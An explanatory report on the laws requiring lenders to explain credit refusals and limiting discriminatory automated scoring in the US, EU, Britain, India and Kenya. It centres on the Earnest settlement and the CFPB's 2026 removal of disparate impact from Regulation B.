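The sample notice in Regulation B has boxes for "No credit file" and "Limited credit experience", so a lender can lawfully give either as a reason. But under the instructions, ticking the closest box is not enough if the true reason isn't on the form. Whether "insufficient credit history" satisfies the law therefore depends on how the lender reached its decision.

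Suppose an applicant has no credit file, three overdrafts and a low bank balance. If a lender rejects everyone without a file and never looks at her bank data, "no credit file" is an accurate and complete reason for refusing her.

The second lender scores all three facts. When she is compared with all applicants, her missing file accounts for 1.08 of the 2.33 gap in her score, and her balance and overdrafts account for the other 1.25. A notice that listed only the missing file would leave more than half of the gap unexplained, and would probably break the rule against omitting a principal reason.

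The third lender has a separate model for people without files. Everyone it scores lacks a file, so "insufficient credit history" would be false.

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which are guidance for the agencies that enforce consumer law. In 2022, it rejected the excuse that a model is too complicated to explain. In 2023, it warned against relying on the sample checklist. For example, a lender whose model refuses someone because of her profession should not give "insufficient projected income" as the reason.

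The CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check whether either circular is still in effect before relying on it. Withdrawal would change little, because the circulars only interpreted a duty that comes from the Act and Regulation B. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 but did not change its section on adverse action notices, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, a non-profit that supports consumer lawyers.

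A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants find out where the data behind a refusal came from. If the lender used a credit bureau's report, it must name the bureau, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. If the lender used information from another outside source, it must tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask in writing what kind of information it was. Someone refused because of a landlord's mistaken record might discover the mistake this way, but only if she notices that she can ask and writes to the lender.

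### The Earnest case

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with Earnest Operations, which mainly makes and refinances private student loans. The case is especially relevant to newcomers because it involved a possible proxy for race, a rule about immigration status and inaccurate refusal notices. The attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations, which no court has tested. Earnest denies them all and denies breaking any law.

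Until 13 September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing loans used the cohort default rate, a US Department of Education figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. The default rate counted towards the applicant's score, and a higher score brought a better interest rate. A borrower who had never missed a payment could therefore lose points because other former students of her college had defaulted. The attorney general alleges that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to be penalised, both in approvals and in loan terms.

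The settlement document contains no approval rates, so the size of the difference is unknown. It also has no evidence on whether the college's default rate predicted repayment within each racial group, so it can't show whether the rate was an unintended proxy.

Until 30 June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused anyone who was not a citizen and did not have a green card, the US permit for permanent residence. It applied this rule at the first screening, before applicants submitted a full application, and did not consider whether they could repay. If the engineer from Bangalore was in Chicago on a temporary work visa, her salary and bank records would have made no difference, and neither better alternative data nor a better scoring model could have helped her.

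The attorney general cautiously alleged that the rule "created a risk of a disparate outcome" by national origin. One likely reason for the caution is that US law distinguishes immigration status from national origin. Regulation B lets a lender consider an applicant's immigration status, for example to work out whether it could still collect the debt if she left the country.

The inaccurate notices resulted from a drop-down menu, from which employees chose between one and three reasons when they refused an application by hand. Various versions of the menu left out some of the educational factors that the models used, such as the college's default rate, its rank and the type of degree, so an employee whose reason was missing picked another one.

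Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons for refusing applications. When that model gave no specific reason, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had refused the application, without being able to see how the scoring model had reached its result.

Earnest's early refinancing model was a scorecard whose factors and weights people had chosen by hand, so in principle anyone at the company could have read the true reasons for a decision from it. A readable model therefore doesn't guarantee accurate letters if the software that produces them can't express those reasons.

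The case also illustrates the risks of human review. Until 2018, underwriters could overrule the model on approval and price. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written guidance on how to balance them, and no established way to record exceptions. An underwriter could, for example, offer better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm. The attorney general alleges that people with similar finances sometimes got different results, and that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to reproduce its earlier decisions.

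Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million. The attorney general decides how to use the money, so the borrowers whom Earnest refused won't necessarily receive any of it. The company also agreed to:

- stop using the cohort default rate and school rank in any model
- end the green-card rule, if it was still in use, and not reproduce it in another form
- test its models and automatic-refusal rules every year for unfair outcomes
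- document its underwriting decisions and keep those records for four years
- use interpretable models, and be able to check every reason on every notice
- not ask applicants for access to their social media accounts.

Earnest must also review its own compliance, correct any problems and report to the attorney general, then report again each year for three years. The requirement to use interpretable models goes further than Regulation B, which lets a lender use any model as long as the lender can accurately state the reasons for its decisions.

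Such failures are hard to detect from outside. In this case, the state examined internal chats, written policies and several versions of a menu. A refused applicant saw only a plausible reason and could not know that an employee had picked it because the real one wasn't on the list. A lack of complaints about a lender's notices is therefore poor evidence that the notices are accurate.

One settlement can't show how common the problem is, because regulators don't choose lenders to investigate at random. The document also doesn't include how many people received a wrong reason or what they did next. Earnest had stopped using the college default rate almost eight years before it settled, so most of those affected had probably borrowed elsewhere or given up long before.

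### The end of disparate impact in Regulation B

Parts of the Massachusetts case relied on the idea that a lender can break the Equal Credit Opportunity Act without meaning to discriminate. The CFPB has since rejected this idea, known as disparate impact, and removed it from Regulation B. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), was published on 22 April and has been in force since 21 July.

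The regulation had recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test", since 1977. A lender could justify a practice with such an impact only by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means couldn't reasonably meet as well. Under the new text, the Act contains no effects test.

Neutral criteria can be unlawful if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait. A lender that refuses phones set to Arabic in order to keep out Arab customers therefore breaks the law. The invented lender probably doesn't, because nobody intended its model to give foreign phone contacts too much weight.

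It is less clear what happens when a lender learns from an audit that an input works mainly as a proxy and keeps it because it is profitable. Several commenters asked the CFPB to specify what statistics could or couldn't prove, but it left the question to the courts. Some lenders might decide it is safer not to audit. Two consultancies that test lending models for bias allege in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that they have already lost work because of the rule. They have a financial interest in overturning the rule, but the losses they allege are consistent with lenders testing less.

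The CFPB bases its main argument on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to an action's consequences as well as its motive. The Fair Housing Act, for example, prohibits refusing to sell or rent a home, or making one "otherwise" unavailable, because of race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no similar phrase and only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a protected trait.

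The CFPB also argues that the effects test can defeat the Act's purpose, because a lender that fears liability for unequal results may try to even them out by considering race when it sets its policies, which could itself be unconstitutional. The agency adds that the test may burden developers of AI models that could expand access to credit. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), industry groups that supported the rule also raised concerns about unnecessary burdens.

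Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The National Fair Housing Alliance and the other plaintiffs argue that "on the basis of" covers effects, because the Supreme Court used that phrase in a 1971 employment case when it first recognised disparate impact. A 1976 Senate report named that case as a guide to the lending law. Congress also declined to pass bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination.

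They argue that, in practice, automated models can "bake in" past discrimination without anyone intending it. The CFPB replies that intentionally using proxies to discriminate is still illegal, and that if some harmful practices now escape liability, that follows from the law Congress wrote.

The most awkward precedent for the CFPB is the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that another section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. Like the lending law, that section has no wording about consequences. The CFPB distinguishes the two by arguing that a nearby exemption for property appraisers would be pointless unless lenders and appraisers could be liable for effects. The lending law has no equivalent exemption. The argument is respectable, but it relies heavily on one exemption, and the CFPB concedes that the Court gave little explanation for its conclusion.

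Lower courts offer limited guidance on whether the lending law covers disparate impact. The CFPB counts two appeals courts that have found it does and two that have assumed so without deciding. None analysed the law's wording closely, and the Supreme Court later set aside one of the decisions on other grounds.

The rule also means that for-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes, which serve groups that would otherwise struggle to borrow. A programme for people with no credit file needs no special exemption, because having no file is not a protected trait.

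The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. It now covers only spoken or written statements and images, not a lender's other practices, and encouraging one group to apply does not count as discouraging everyone else. NCLC points out that lenders that advertise online can choose very precisely who sees an offer. People who never see it don't apply, so they never receive a refusal or the reasons for one.

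### Two lawsuits, and what state law still covers

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May 2026 in Washington, DC. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, so the new version has applied to lenders since July. The two sides will be filing arguments until 12 January 2027, so a decision before then is unlikely.

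The National Urban League (a civil rights organisation) and a group of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, challenging the same three changes. Rouzer (2026) announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent the plaintiffs.

Consumer Finance Monitor expects the first case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the majority may well side with the CFPB. Meanwhile, judges in other lending cases can disagree with the agency, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts must interpret statutes for themselves. An applicant can still claim disparate impact under the Act, but she has to persuade a judge that the CFPB has misread it.

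The table shows where US applicants stand for now.

| | Mortgage | Credit card or personal loan |
|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons for a refusal | Required by federal law | Required by federal law |
| Intentional discrimination, including by proxy | Illegal under federal law | Illegal under federal law |
| Disparate impact | Fair Housing Act and some state laws | Some state laws, or if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |

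First-time borrowers usually start with a card or a small loan, where federal protection has shrunk the most. The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation.

State law now matters more. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. In May 2026, Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law.

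If Massachusetts brought the Earnest case today, it could no longer rely on Regulation B for its claim about the college default rate or for its green-card claim as originally worded. It would have to argue that those practices were unfair under state law. Its claim about inaccurate notices would be as strong as before.

New Jersey has gone furthest, with a detailed rule on disparate impact that its civil rights agency adopted in December 2025. The rule covers home lending, among other things. On 3 September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) summarises the complaint, in which the association says that state officials have named credit history and minimum income as practices the rule covers, and have said that its provisions on automated decisions apply to lending.

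According to the association, a challenger can use national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't have to show that a gap is large or statistically significant. The lender must then prove that no other option would have been less discriminatory. The association argues that the safest way to comply would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids.

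Its complaint about statistics is partly justified. Census figures describe everyone in an area, including people who never applied, so a gap could reflect who applies as much as whom the lender approves. But data on a lender's own applicants can be just as misleading, as in the earlier example of the app that required a domestic bank login.

### What European courts mean by "meaningful information"

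EU data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. It also lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice has applied these rules to credit scores in two rulings.

The first, decided on 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and explained its method only in general terms. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

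The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise each company could have said the other was responsible, since the bank didn't know how the score worked and the bureau hadn't refused the loan. The ruling matters for scores based on alternative data because lenders often buy them from outside companies. A bureau whose score counts as an automated decision needs a legal basis, such as the applicant's explicit consent, and must normally offer human intervention and a way to contest the result.

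The second ruling, on 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22), began with a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused the customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's finances inadequate, and the customer wanted to know why.

The court decided that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the invented applicant that she needed another $200 in her account.

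A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

American applicants receive reasons, or an offer of them, without having to know the law. Europeans who rely on these rulings must ask and may have to press for an answer, but they can then learn more. Both rulings exist because someone persisted for years after a refusal. The rulings establish what the law requires but don't show how many companies comply.

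### New European rules on consumer credit and AI

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, is more practical for most borrowers. It covers loans of up to €100,000, including many small and pay-later loans that earlier rules left out. A lender that refuses an application must promptly tell the applicant and, where relevant, say that it used automated processing.

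The applicant can then ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her own view and a review of the decision. The right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve the computer's result. A newcomer could use it to present a foreign credit record.

The directive also limits lenders' use of alternative data. Lenders may not assess creditworthiness using social networks or sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. The information they use must be necessary, proportionate and about the applicant's financial and economic circumstances. Bank transactions easily fit that description, but typing habits and phone models would be much harder to justify, even if they predict default well.

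The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Providers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data and design for human oversight. A person who believes a decision has harmed her will be able to ask the lender for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if no other EU law already gives her that right. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

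### Britain, India and Kenya

Britain has no equivalent of the American notice. The FCA imposes no specific duty to explain AI decisions and relies on general rules, above all the Consumer Duty of 2023, which requires firms to communicate in ways customers can understand. A lender that refuses someone because of information from a credit reference agency must name the agency, but doesn't have to list the facts that counted against the applicant.

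Parliament loosened data protection law's restrictions on automated decisions in 2025, but firms must still tell people about significant ones, let them respond, and provide human intervention if they ask. Under the Equality Act 2010, Britain's version of disparate impact law, a lender must also be able to justify a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

India deals more directly with people who have no credit history. In January 2025, the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, advised lenders not to reject first-time borrowers just because they lack a credit record. Its fair-practice rules also require lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal in writing. A lender that follows the advice should therefore never give "no credit history" as the only reason. But the advice doesn't oblige anyone to lend, and a lender that wants to refuse an applicant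 can usually cite another reason.

The Reserve Bank also bars digital lending apps from reading a borrower's contacts, call logs and media files. The ban protects privacy and removes some likely proxies, including foreign phone contacts, but it removes information a lender might have used to approve someone with no bank record.

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 requires a company to tell people in writing when a computer alone has made a decision that significantly affects them. They can then ask the company to reconsider, or to make a new decision that isn't fully automated. Mutiso, of the digital lenders' association, wants lenders to give a specific reason for each refusal, but the Act doesn't clearly require one. A lender could at least text a borrower with a basic phone to say that a computer refused her and which number to call for a review.
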